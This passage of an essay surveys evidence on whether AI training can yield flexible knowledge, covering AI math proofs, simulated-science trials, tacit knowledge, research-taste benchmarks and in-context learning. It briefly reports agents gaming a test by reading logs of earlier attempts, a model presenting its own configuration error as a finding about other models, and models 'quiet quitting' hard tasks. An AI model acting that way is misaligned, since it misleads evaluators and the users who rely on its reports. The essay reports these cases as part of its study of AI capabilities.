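Experts who have studied the proofs give mixed reports of their quality. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an OpenAI proof on a problem he had left open in 2016. The problem is how quickly two cooperating players who share quantum entanglement become less likely to win every copy of a game as they play more copies at once. He says the proof begins where his paper left off and uses further techniques to overcome the limits of his strategy. About a month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5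 on the same problem, and it made little progress.

In *Even more on AI and math*, the mathematician who posed a different problem found the AI's solution unsatisfying. It gave little intuition and introduced a lot of notation, as if its author had "powered through to an extreme extent" where most people would have looked for a simpler approach.

Fortnow (2026) points out in *Reading Messy Proofs* that human proofs are often hard to follow at first too. He says he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of one landmark theorem, and that Irit Dinur later found a much better one. Researchers have already begun simplifying the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days, and Cook (2026) described another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*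 (2026) derives the refutation from a broader theory. Simplifying a proof and fitting it into a theory are also ways of using knowledge flexibly, and a model that produces a correct but opaque proof has not done either.

### Solving a stated problem and framing a new concept

All three of these results answered existing questions. Impagliazzo and Paturi instead contributed a new hypothesis in 1999. They noticed that a single assumption about 3-SAT could explain why many different problems are hard to solve quickly, and they stated it precisely enough for others to use. They proved nothing about whether it was true, and it turned out to be false, but it guided work in a large part of the field for a quarter of a century.

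Current training methods are much better suited to solving open problems than to inventing new concepts. A proof checker can determine within minutes whether a model has proved a theorem, which provides the signal that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs. No program can determine whether a new hypothesis will be fruitful, so researchers have to find out by using it, which may take decades.

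The two kinds of work overlap, because solving a hard problem often requires inventing something. OpenAI's refutation defines an object called a *design*. For a given position of the dial, a design divides the switches into groups, assigns each rule to a group and limits how much information about the other groups each one needs. No one had asked the model for such an object. The design is a small new concept, and other researchers may or may not find uses for it.

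In May, Gasarch suggested that AI's success with the unit distance problem might be a rare event, helped by the fact that the necessary mathematics was already known. By September, in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026), he thought this suggestion had aged badly. He also suspects that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics, so requiring a machine to invent new mathematics would set a standard that nearly all human mathematicians fail. Fortnow has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still believes some problems are beyond it. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026), he writes, without arguing for it, that P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, "requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own".

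The mathematical results refute the strong form of the third premise, because models have combined and extended knowledge in ways no person had before. The results do not settle whether models can invent concepts that a whole field then uses.

### Zahavy's argument that models cannot "jump"

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can't invent new scientific axioms. The paper starts from the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case: cars with flat batteries won't start, this car's battery is flat, so it won't start. *Induction* infers the rule from observations of many cars. *Abduction* starts from a surprising result and guesses what would explain it: the car won't start, so perhaps its battery is flat. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly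 mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces new axioms.

His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no known errors. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which scientists blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had very little to learn from, and it might well have explained the drift with an extra planet instead of a new theory of space and time.

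Einstein began by imagining that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. From this he inferred the *equivalence principle*, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy believes Einstein could make this inference because he knew from experience what both feel like, whereas a language model has only read about falling. He proposes giving models a simulated world to act in, where they could, for example, cut a lift's cable and see what happens inside.

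He concedes that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the whole theory, and might even catch the error that delayed Einstein and his collaborator Marcel Grossmann by two years. They had discarded nearly correct equations because they wrongly thought these could not reproduce Newton's law.

The results in mathematics do not directly contradict Zahavy, who limits his proposal to the physical sciences and counts formal proof as deduction. But finding a proof involves more than deducing each line from earlier ones, as a proof checker does. Before it could check anything, the model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis had to guess that changing the rules would make a complicated puzzle countable. It worked backward from the desired result to something that would produce it, which resembles abduction.

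Zahavy's own account of the ARC-AGI puzzles is a bigger problem for his argument. He writes that solving them takes an abductive leap, because they give too few examples for induction and no instructions for deduction. The strongest models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, as well as the games in the test's third version. So models can form explanatory hypotheses, at least about small artificial worlds. This leaves the narrower claim that some hypotheses require bodily experience. Zahavy supports it with one famous case and with Einstein's later descriptions of his own thinking. This is weak evidence for a limit on every possible language model.

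### A trial in worlds with unfamiliar laws

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested models' ability to form hypotheses in a setting closer to science. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth, so remembering textbook science can mislead a model as easily as help it.

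The researchers built a system called Albert, in which copies of one model take different roles. An "explorer" makes the first observations with three to six simulated instruments. A "theorist" proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a "director" chooses one, and a "technician" runs the experiment. When the records grow too long for the context window, a "chronicler" condenses them. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours, until the director submits a theory.

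GPT-5.5 found all the laws in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal law but only two of the five in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics, and some laws were not found by any model. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the roughly 25 laws. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and both models are now out of date.

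The scoring was generous. The researchers counted each model's best of three attempts in each world and did not penalize false laws, so a model that reported three true laws and two invented ones scored the same as one that reported only the three true laws. Scientists also have to know which hypotheses to reject, and the scoring did not reward this. The researchers had to close a loophole after some agents looked through the logs of earlier attempts instead of doing their own experiments.

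Even so, the partial successes are evidence that models can find rules they haven't already seen, though not that they can frame new concepts. The designers chose the laws and the instruments, so somebody had usually already decided to measure the quantities that mattered, whereas Einstein had to change what physicists meant by time.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing this more directly by training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If the model succeeded, it could not have taken the theory from its training data.

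To test Zahavy's claim, the training text would have to stop before 1907, when Einstein published the equivalence principle. Text up to 1911 would already include the jump that Zahavy thinks a model can't make. A model trained on it would still have to work out that gravity is curved geometry, find the right mathematics and arrive at the equations. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but Zahavy thinks a model might manage much of it.

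Michael Hla trained a small language model from scratch on text from before 1900, then gave it observations from landmark experiments and prompted it to explain them. Some of its answers came close to later physics, including the ideas that light is made up of definite quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. But the model was too small to reason at length, and it did not develop either idea into a theory.

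These answers are intriguing but weak evidence. Hla chose the observations knowing what they had led to, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself that a fact physicists had known for centuries, the way bodies fall, still needed explaining. A reader who knows modern physics will also notice the one sentence that sounds like Einstein and forget the others. A stricter test would fix the questions in advance, count every answer, and have judges compare the model's good guesses with its equally confident bad ones. Others have since trained a larger model, talkie, on text from before 1931, but that text includes general relativity, so talkie can't be used for this test.

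A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a modern training set, so the model might fail because it is weak in general. A tester should first check that it can pass a physics exam of the period. If it did well on the exam but still did not come close to relativity after as much searching as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes, the critics would have a strong case.

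A success would need equally careful checking, because later knowledge can leak into training. Old books often survive in later editions whose prefaces mention later discoveries, and scanned documents may carry the wrong date. Reinforcement learning can also leak knowledge if a modern model writes the practice problems or grades the answers, since this can unintentionally steer the model trained on old texts towards modern physics. If a model with no such help and a training cut-off before 1907 reached the equivalence principle and then the field equations, it would show that learning from text, followed by practice, can produce a fundamental scientific concept, and that Zahavy is wrong to claim this takes a body or a simulation of one.

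## Tacit knowledge and judgement in professional work

A program can check a proof, but not whether a lawyer's advice was wise or an editor was right to cut a chapter. People who do such work rely heavily on *tacit knowledge*, which they show in their performance but cannot fully put into words. If current methods fail to teach models to use knowledge flexibly, the failure should be easiest to find in this kind of work.

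The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave tacit knowledge its name. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for instance, without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side of the fall, and for a given tilt the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the turn should be a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

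People also use "tacit" for things they could write down but haven't, such as which client hates phone calls. A model can use this knowledge once somebody records it. Polanyi's point is about whatever knowledge remains after people have written down all they can.

### Dreyfus on experts and rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, developers built *expert systems* by interviewing specialists and writing their answers as if–then rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that such programs could not match the specialists. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor names, while an experienced driver goes by the feel of the car, usually without noticing. If asked for rules, the experienced driver gives the ones he learned as a beginner and no longer uses. A program built from those rules will therefore perform like a competent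 learner.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that he wasn't choosing his moves by conscious calculation. Some expertise can be put into words, though. Chi and colleagues rewrote what physicists told them about inclined planes as rules that ended in methods for solving the problem.

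Dreyfus's argument applies much less well to a trained network, because nobody has to state the patterns it learns. In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes giving ChatGPT part of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012. After nine paragraphs it confidently named him as the author, but it could not point to any phrase or habit that gave him away. Like a cyclist, the model had a skill it couldn't explain.

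The Dreyfus brothers were more hopeful about networks than about rules. In a 1988 essay they argued that a network would generalise the way people do only if it shared their sense of which things are alike, and that sharing it might require a human-like body and human needs. Language models have since acquired a good deal of that sense from text alone, so the objection no longer looks decisive.

The older argument still applies to the instructions people give a model after its release. One of Lee's readers comments that a model can do a person's own task only as well as that person can write instructions for it, unless the next model is trained on the task. This is too strong, since a model can also learn from examples in its context window, but tacit knowledge is most likely to go missing when people have to write instructions for a task the model wasn't trained on.

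### What finished work leaves out

Steve Newman argued in *Process vs. Product* that language models learn from the results of skilled work rather than the work itself. Their training data includes published novels and working code, but not the discarded drafts or the debugging. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, failed in ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573, and Newman pointed out that schools teach long multiplication by showing pupils the steps rather than thousands of answers.

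A possible remedy is to record people at work. Newman describes a Google system trained on the sequence of edits that programmers made. Given a blank file, it wrote a simple working program and then added features, as a programmer might. But such a record still omits what a programmer thinks during a five-minute pause between edits.

Trial and error is another remedy, and in the form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards it has worked better than Newman expected, at least where a program can score the result. He was largely right about what pretraining misses, but he doubted that models would write out their reasoning step by step on complex tasks, which leading models now do routinely. He also asked how anyone would score a million novels, and that question is still open.

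### Learning on the job

In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel described trying to use models to help produce his podcast. The models were passable at jobs such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips, but they did not get better at them as an employee would. He argued that people are useful mainly because of "their ability to build up context, interrogate their own failures" and improve with practice.

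Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At a student's first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong for the next student to read. However good the notes become, no student will play well, because each one is picking up the instrument for the first time.

Lee makes a similar argument about agents that keep notes. He imagines an office that hires a different temp every week, each of whom spends hours documenting the work for the next. This arrangement would suit a receptionist's job fairly well but would fail in jobs where people build up an understanding over months. As an intern at Google in 2010, Lee needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database. He thinks scientists' discoveries often begin as hunches they cannot yet express. Notes cannot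 pass on such a hunch, and Lee quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that "your agent is just its files". Lee concludes that people will have to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years.

Lee accepts that a model reads far faster than an intern, so its notes can be much more detailed. The comparison with temps also leaves out an advantage of copying, since each temp is a different person but every session uses the same weights. If a model forms a hunch from a set of laboratory records, a new session that reads the same records will probably form a similar one. The hunch is lost only if the records are too long to reread or the hunch depended on something nobody recorded.

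The mathematical results of October also count against Lee's conclusion. Anthropic's model wrote many times more text than fits in a context window while refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so fixed weights did not stop it from making progress on a long problem. But mathematics is a favourable case because mathematicians write down most of what matters for a proof and a checker catches bad hunches, neither of which is true of work on Patel's podcast.

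### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, drafting short articles and designing graphics. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders score each piece of work by the share of an employee's requirements that it meets, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong reports that in the November test, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did, but fell short of the employee standard.

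Many of the failures came from poor judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's charts and still produced one with too much information, so it had not learned to see in them what an Epoch designer would. In November, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve a draft by reviewing it.

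A score of 82% doesn't mean that a model saves 82% of the labour, because somebody has to find and fix the faults in its work. But Epoch's averages understate what models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. A capable newcomer might also fall short of Epoch's standard in her first week, since part of it is house style. Patel's point is that her employer would expect her to meet it after a few months.

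Professional judgement also includes noticing what a client has not asked about. In one of the 50 simulated tax cases in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a woman called Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024, asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would keep a tax break that excludes up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that if the sale fell through and she sold after the end of August 2027, she would lose the tax break, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years.

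### Choosing experiments

Researchers call the judgement behind good research *taste*, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested everything except the choice of problem, using eight tasks from AI research such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test only proposed experiments and drew conclusions. A separate agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single graphics chip for up to 40 hours.

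The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same conditions and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret them. For each task, the best expert's attempt was the baseline. A model that took 20 hours to match a score the expert reached in 40 counted as twice as efficient. GPT-4 scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months.

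This is strong evidence that current methods can teach a substantial part of research judgement, especially because the model's typical run had to beat the best of several experts. The speed of progress is less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the quality of the final results, not how quickly models reached them, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no acceleration.

The models still had weaknesses. The best experts began by repeating an experiment to measure how much its results varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. However, the experts' submissions contained none either, and 72% of them combined existing methods, so lack of invention does not distinguish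 the models from the experts on these tasks.

### Judging research proposals

Models do much worse at judging research before anyone carries it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. In the final test, the model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs about which they reported strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

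The test has only 92 pairs, however. A score of 60% is about 55 of them, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of any skill. The answers counted as correct are also opinions. Even on pairs chosen for high confidence, researchers would disagree with the answer almost a quarter of the time, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see who was right. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the resources allowed were too limited for a considered opinion.

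### Why the measurements disagree

TasteVal gives a model a score after each experiment, so the model can drop a bad idea after a few hours and try something else. In TASTE, the model gets one guess and no feedback. Models do well on TasteVal and badly on TASTE, as would be expected if they are better at learning from results than at predicting them.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether feedback matters by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison could see their scores, which may have made the models look worse relative to people. Still, one would expect such a drop if much of the models' success depended on having a clear score to aim at.

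The tests also cover different parts of judgement. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. TasteVal supplies the question, so it doesn't test the skill at which models did worse in political science, choosing what to study.

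A clear score is not always enough. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the paper's gains. This was a single comparison, with a method that people had already found to work well. The result suggests that models can achieve a lot by adjusting and combining known techniques, enough to beat experts on TasteVal, but that some advances require more.

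### Whether trial and error can build judgement

Defenders of current methods can reply that trial and error teaches tacit skill. People learn to cycle by wobbling and correcting, not from Polanyi's rule, and reinforcement learning similarly lets a model learn a skill that nobody has stated. DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human experts at the board game Go and then found new strategies by playing against itself. On this view, models can acquire professional judgement wherever they can act and see the results.

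Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, and that the same methods work more slowly on tasks that are harder to check. He cites a set of realistic legal tasks, of which GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* similarly reports that, according to human judges, the newest models complete substantially more real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Todd also uses TasteVal to show that research taste is improving, although that test doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on.

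The reply succeeds where results arrive quickly and cheaply. At $282 a run, a thousand attempts at a TasteVal task would cost $282,000, which a leading laboratory could easily afford. But if a developer wants to teach a model which research projects are worth starting, and each project takes six months to evaluate, a thousand attempts would take 500 years in sequence or require a thousand research teams working at once. People face this problem too, and a manager who makes a few such decisions in her career may never find out which of her hunches to trust. She still learns something from each one, so models would need to become more sample-efficient to do as well from the same experience.

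Developers can avoid the wait by having experts list what good work contains and rewarding a model for including it. The list for Anna's case could include mentioning the August deadline. But this brings back Dreyfus's problem, because the experts again have to say what they know. The model will learn to mention the deadlines that somebody thought to list, and it may or may not learn to look for others. Training on real outcomes avoids this difficulty, since a missed deadline costs the client money whether or not anyone listed it.

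Even when trial and error works, it normally takes place before a model's release, while much professional knowledge is specific to one employer. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, but this was progress from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) instead had models play a complex game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly and found little evidence that they learned from experience. That test used the models of July, and GPT-6 Astra has since learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 while playing them. But those games are small and have definite goals, whereas a new employee at Epoch has to work out over months, from occasional comments on her drafts, what her colleagues mean by a good chart.

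## Whether learning in the context window can replace changing the weights

When an employee spends months learning her colleagues' taste, her brain changes. A language model's weights stay fixed, so anything it learns on the job has to fit in its context window. If a long enough window can replace changing the weights, then current methods already allow learning on the job, and the fourth premise loses much of its support. Dario Amodei has suggested that longer windows might be enough. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued in a March 2026 essay that they are not, because "you can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn".

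### Byrnes's argument

Imitation learning means training a system to predict what someone or something else will do next. Pretraining is the best-known example. Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean developing new ways of understanding a subject, each built on earlier ones, rather than just keeping track of information. One of his examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with random weights and became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. Another is a teenager who spends 20 years becoming an expert. He thinks no set of notes could replace the teenager's 20 years, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

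He then imagines a transformer trained to imitate a program that is learning the video game Breakout. The program plays badly at first and improves over a million steps as a learning rule changes its weights. Once the transformer has learned to predict the program's moves, its own weights are frozen and it has to play without the program. Byrnes expects it to play roughly as well as the program it imitated, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves. To do that, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights using only the temporary activity of its own fixed network.

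Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few such changes. He also accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could imitate all of them, since it could consider every possible program, including the learning rule itself. But he claims that for real networks, the only practical way to get the result of millions of updates is to carry them out.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

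In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes develops a second thought experiment that is closer to how people use language models. Suppose a developer trains a model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books do not answer directly, or take the subject further.

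The subject suits his purpose because its concepts build on one another. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), for instance, turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3). The result points in the same direction as the original, which makes (1, 1) an *eigenvector* of that matrix. Someone who doesn't know how a matrix acts on a vector can't understand what an eigenvector is, and won't be able to follow the next chapter when it uses eigenvectors to explain something else.

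Each token passes through a transformer's layers only once, which is why the questions about Tesla's age and element 86 were hard. When the network processes the 72nd token, its fourth layer can use what the first three layers computed for the 12th token, but not what the seventh layer computed. A longer textbook therefore gives the model more text to read but doesn't allow a longer chain of reasoning in any one pass. For example, a hypothetical network with 40 layers that needs five of them to construct each new concept from the one before would run out of layers after eight concepts. Concepts already in the weights need far fewer layers, because the early layers recognise them immediately.

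A model can also write out its reasoning, but Byrnes thinks this makes no difference. The weights don't change from one token to the next, so the network processes the textbook "with fresh eyes" each time, and each time it is "gobbledygook". A person who opened the same textbook would be just as lost at first. After some weeks, both the textbook and her own notes would begin to make sense to her, because learning had changed her brain. If she could send those notes back in time to herself on the first day, her earlier self wouldn't understand them.

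Byrnes supports this view by noting that developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models have trouble with private software unlike anything on the internet. Both facts would also fit a weaker view, that models can learn from the context window but learn less well from it than from training.

### What a model gains by writing things down

According to the main reply in the discussion, the number of layers does limit what a model can work out in one pass, and models of the time were bad at this kind of learning. But when a model writes a token, a result from the last layer goes back into the first. In the example above, the model could write that the matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), then that (3, 3) is three times (1, 1), and finally that (1, 1) is an eigenvector. Each line is one short step from the line before, however long the chain becomes.

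Byrnes answers that the model's reasoning only adds more text to the textbooks, making an "extended textbook". He argues that if such a model couldn't understand eigenvectors from any textbook within a single pass, extra pages wouldn't help, since the books presumably contain good explanations already. He accepts that a model can follow a procedure step by step, as any computer can, but doesn't count this as understanding.

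This answer underrates what the extra pages can contain. The model can write down exactly the intermediate result its next step requires, which a textbook's author can't do without knowing what question the reader will face. Byrnes's argument requires that understanding a subject well enough to extend it can't be divided into steps like these, which he asserts but doesn't prove. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is some evidence against him, because a model with fixed weights reached it through a long chain of written steps. But that model started from published mathematics and never had to build many layers of unfamiliar concepts from scratch.

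Writing also limits how much information a model can pass from its late layers back to its first. The model card *talkie-web-13b-base-hf* describes a network with 13 billion weights in which each layer passes on a list of 5,120 numbers for every token. Storing that list takes about 82,000 bits. A token chosen from the model's vocabulary of 65,540 carries at most about 16 bits, so a 300-token explanation carries at most about 4,800. Much of what a late layer has computed may therefore be lost when the model writes it out as text.

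The software that runs a language model stores intermediate results for every token so that later tokens can use them. In a related reply, one participant argued that, for the next token, new stored results differ little in principle from new weights. If the model wrote a clear explanation of matrices, the results stored at the explanation's final full stop might hold a usable representation of the idea. Another participant objected that the early layers can use only the results stored by early layers, which have had little processing. The stored results can therefore replace new weights only if the explanation is clear enough for the early layers to use, so the dispute again depends on how much writing can achieve.

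Reinforcement learning might teach models to write such explanations. It could reward a model for finding the analogies that work best for it, and for noticing when a passage has not helped and trying another. *When Memories Get Good* makes a similar proposal, in which training would reward a model for writing notes it can later use and penalise long ones, though its author had not tested the idea. Byrnes extends his claim to this training because it also ends with fixed weights. His case is stronger against training by imitation, because the human texts it has to copy mostly leave out how the writer learned. Reinforcement learning can favour any habit that leads to success, but finding a rare and complicated habit by trial and error may take an enormous number of attempts.

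Some participants thought Byrnes had blamed imitation for a fault of the transformer. A design that fed the last layer's output directly back to the first would avoid both the limit on steps and the limit on how much information written tokens can carry. Byrnes agrees that a network with a large enough internal state could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but he doubts that training would ever make it do so, or that anyone could afford to run it.

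### Training a network to copy a learning process

DeepMind researchers had already tried something close to what Byrnes says can't be done. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, began with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that changes its weights as it learns. In one task, Dark Room, a program starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 moves to find an invisible goal. The researchers ran the algorithm on this task with many different goals and saved 2,000 complete learning histories, from the first attempts to mastery. They then trained a transformer to predict each move from the moves and rewards before it. This is called *algorithm distillation* because the aim is to copy the learning algorithm and not just the skill it produces.

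The transformer then faced new goals with its weights frozen. It explored, found the goal and returned to it in later attempts. It needed less experience than the algorithm it had copied, although that algorithm ended up slightly better. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve. Learning worked well only when the context window covered two to four whole attempts. The method also worked in a three-dimensional maze seen through a camera, and in a grid with a hidden key and a hidden door. The key and door could be placed in 6,561 combinations, and the transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of them in training.

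Byrnes relies on a criticism in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals, and the goal stays in the same place between attempts. The transformer could therefore succeed by following a simple rule, which is to return to the same spot if the last attempt ended in a reward and wander otherwise. This would also explain why the transformer trained on experts failed, since it had never seen an unrewarded attempt and so could not learn how to respond to one. Better evidence of learning to learn would be a transformer that trained only on finding goals and then taught itself a task with keys and locks.

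In the discussion, Byrnes proposed another test. Researchers could stop recording the teacher before it finished improving, then see whether the student surpasses the best play in the recordings. Laskin and colleagues trained on histories that ran until the teacher had mastered the task, so their experiments didn't test this. One participant pointed to later experiments with more varied tasks, but Byrnes found no clear case in them of a student inventing a strategy its teacher had never used.

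GPT-6 Astra has since come closer to this by mastering the games of ARC-AGI-3. It learned by trial and error with fixed weights, and the games are far more varied than Dark Room. Six months earlier, Byrnes had written that nobody had demonstrated such learning in the sense that matters. The result doesn't refute his claim about millions of updates, because the games are small and a player can master one without building up a large body of new concepts.

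### A model from 1930 tries to write Python

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. The nearest equivalent uses talkie, a model with 13 billion weights. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text could hardly have covered programming, since digital computers didn't exist in 1930. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on web pages, which include computer code.

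The researchers tested talkie, its twin and other such pairs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if any worked. Levine and colleagues give the scores only as a chart whose scale ends at 25%, so even the models trained on the web apparently solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. The models trained on old text did far worse, though they improved slowly with size.

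Every correct program from the models trained on older text was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie's prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoding function. Talkie copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. They may be right, but people in 1930 already knew about ciphers and subtraction, so the model only had to express an old idea in a new notation.

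These results agree with Byrnes's prediction but are a weak test of it. According to *talkie-1930-13b-base-hf*, the model card of a converted version, talkie's context window holds 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which must include the examples, the problem and the answer. A Python textbook of 100,000 words would need a window about 65 times as long. In Byrnes's thought experiment, the model fails even with the whole textbook, but talkie had only about a page of code and no explanation of the language. An intelligent person from 1930 would probably not get much further with that page. Talkie also lacked the kind of reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length before they answer.

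Scanning errors also weaken the comparison with the twin. Software converted scanned pages into text and made many mistakes. In the researchers' experiments, conventionally scanned text was only 30% as efficient for training as text transcribed by people, or 70% after simple cleaning, so some of the gap between talkie and its twin may come from these errors and not from the missing code. The training text also included some later material, since talkie can give information about the United Nations, but this would have raised its test score if it had any effect.

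A better experiment would use a model as strong as those of late 2026, with a window large enough for several textbooks. That is a long way off because old text is scarce. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind. Removing one subject from a modern training set, as Byrnes suggests, would be easier, but linear algebra appears in so much of science that removing it thoroughly would also remove a good deal of physics and statistics.

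Another approach is to give modern models material that their training could not have included. *Learning from context is harder than we thought* reports such a test from February 2026. GPT-5.1 solved under 1% of the tasks without the new material and 23.7% with it, and the average across models was 17.2%. GPT-5.1 clearly learned something from the context window but still failed about three quarters of the tasks. Some failures on long tasks of this kind may reflect a lack of effort, since Petty et al. (2026) found models "quiet quitting" on hard problems whose rules were given entirely in the context window. GPT-5.1 is also well behind the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3.

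### The same facts in the window and in the weights

For small bodies of knowledge, putting the information in the context window often works better than training on it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put invented facts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's context window or fine-tuned the model on the same facts. On the fictional celebrities from research on the reversal curse, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly with the facts in its context window but scored near zero after fine-tuning.

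They also built a dataset about 110 kinds of animals and objects, modelled on real ones but with nonsense names, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. The model had to reverse a statement or combine two, for example to infer that gruds are warm-blooded from the statements that gruds are abmes and that abmes are warm-blooded. Putting the statements in the context window still gave better results than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning did better on reversals here than with the celebrities, probably because other facts about the same animals gave clues to the answer. Both methods did very poorly on a category when the only fact given about it was which larger category it belonged to.

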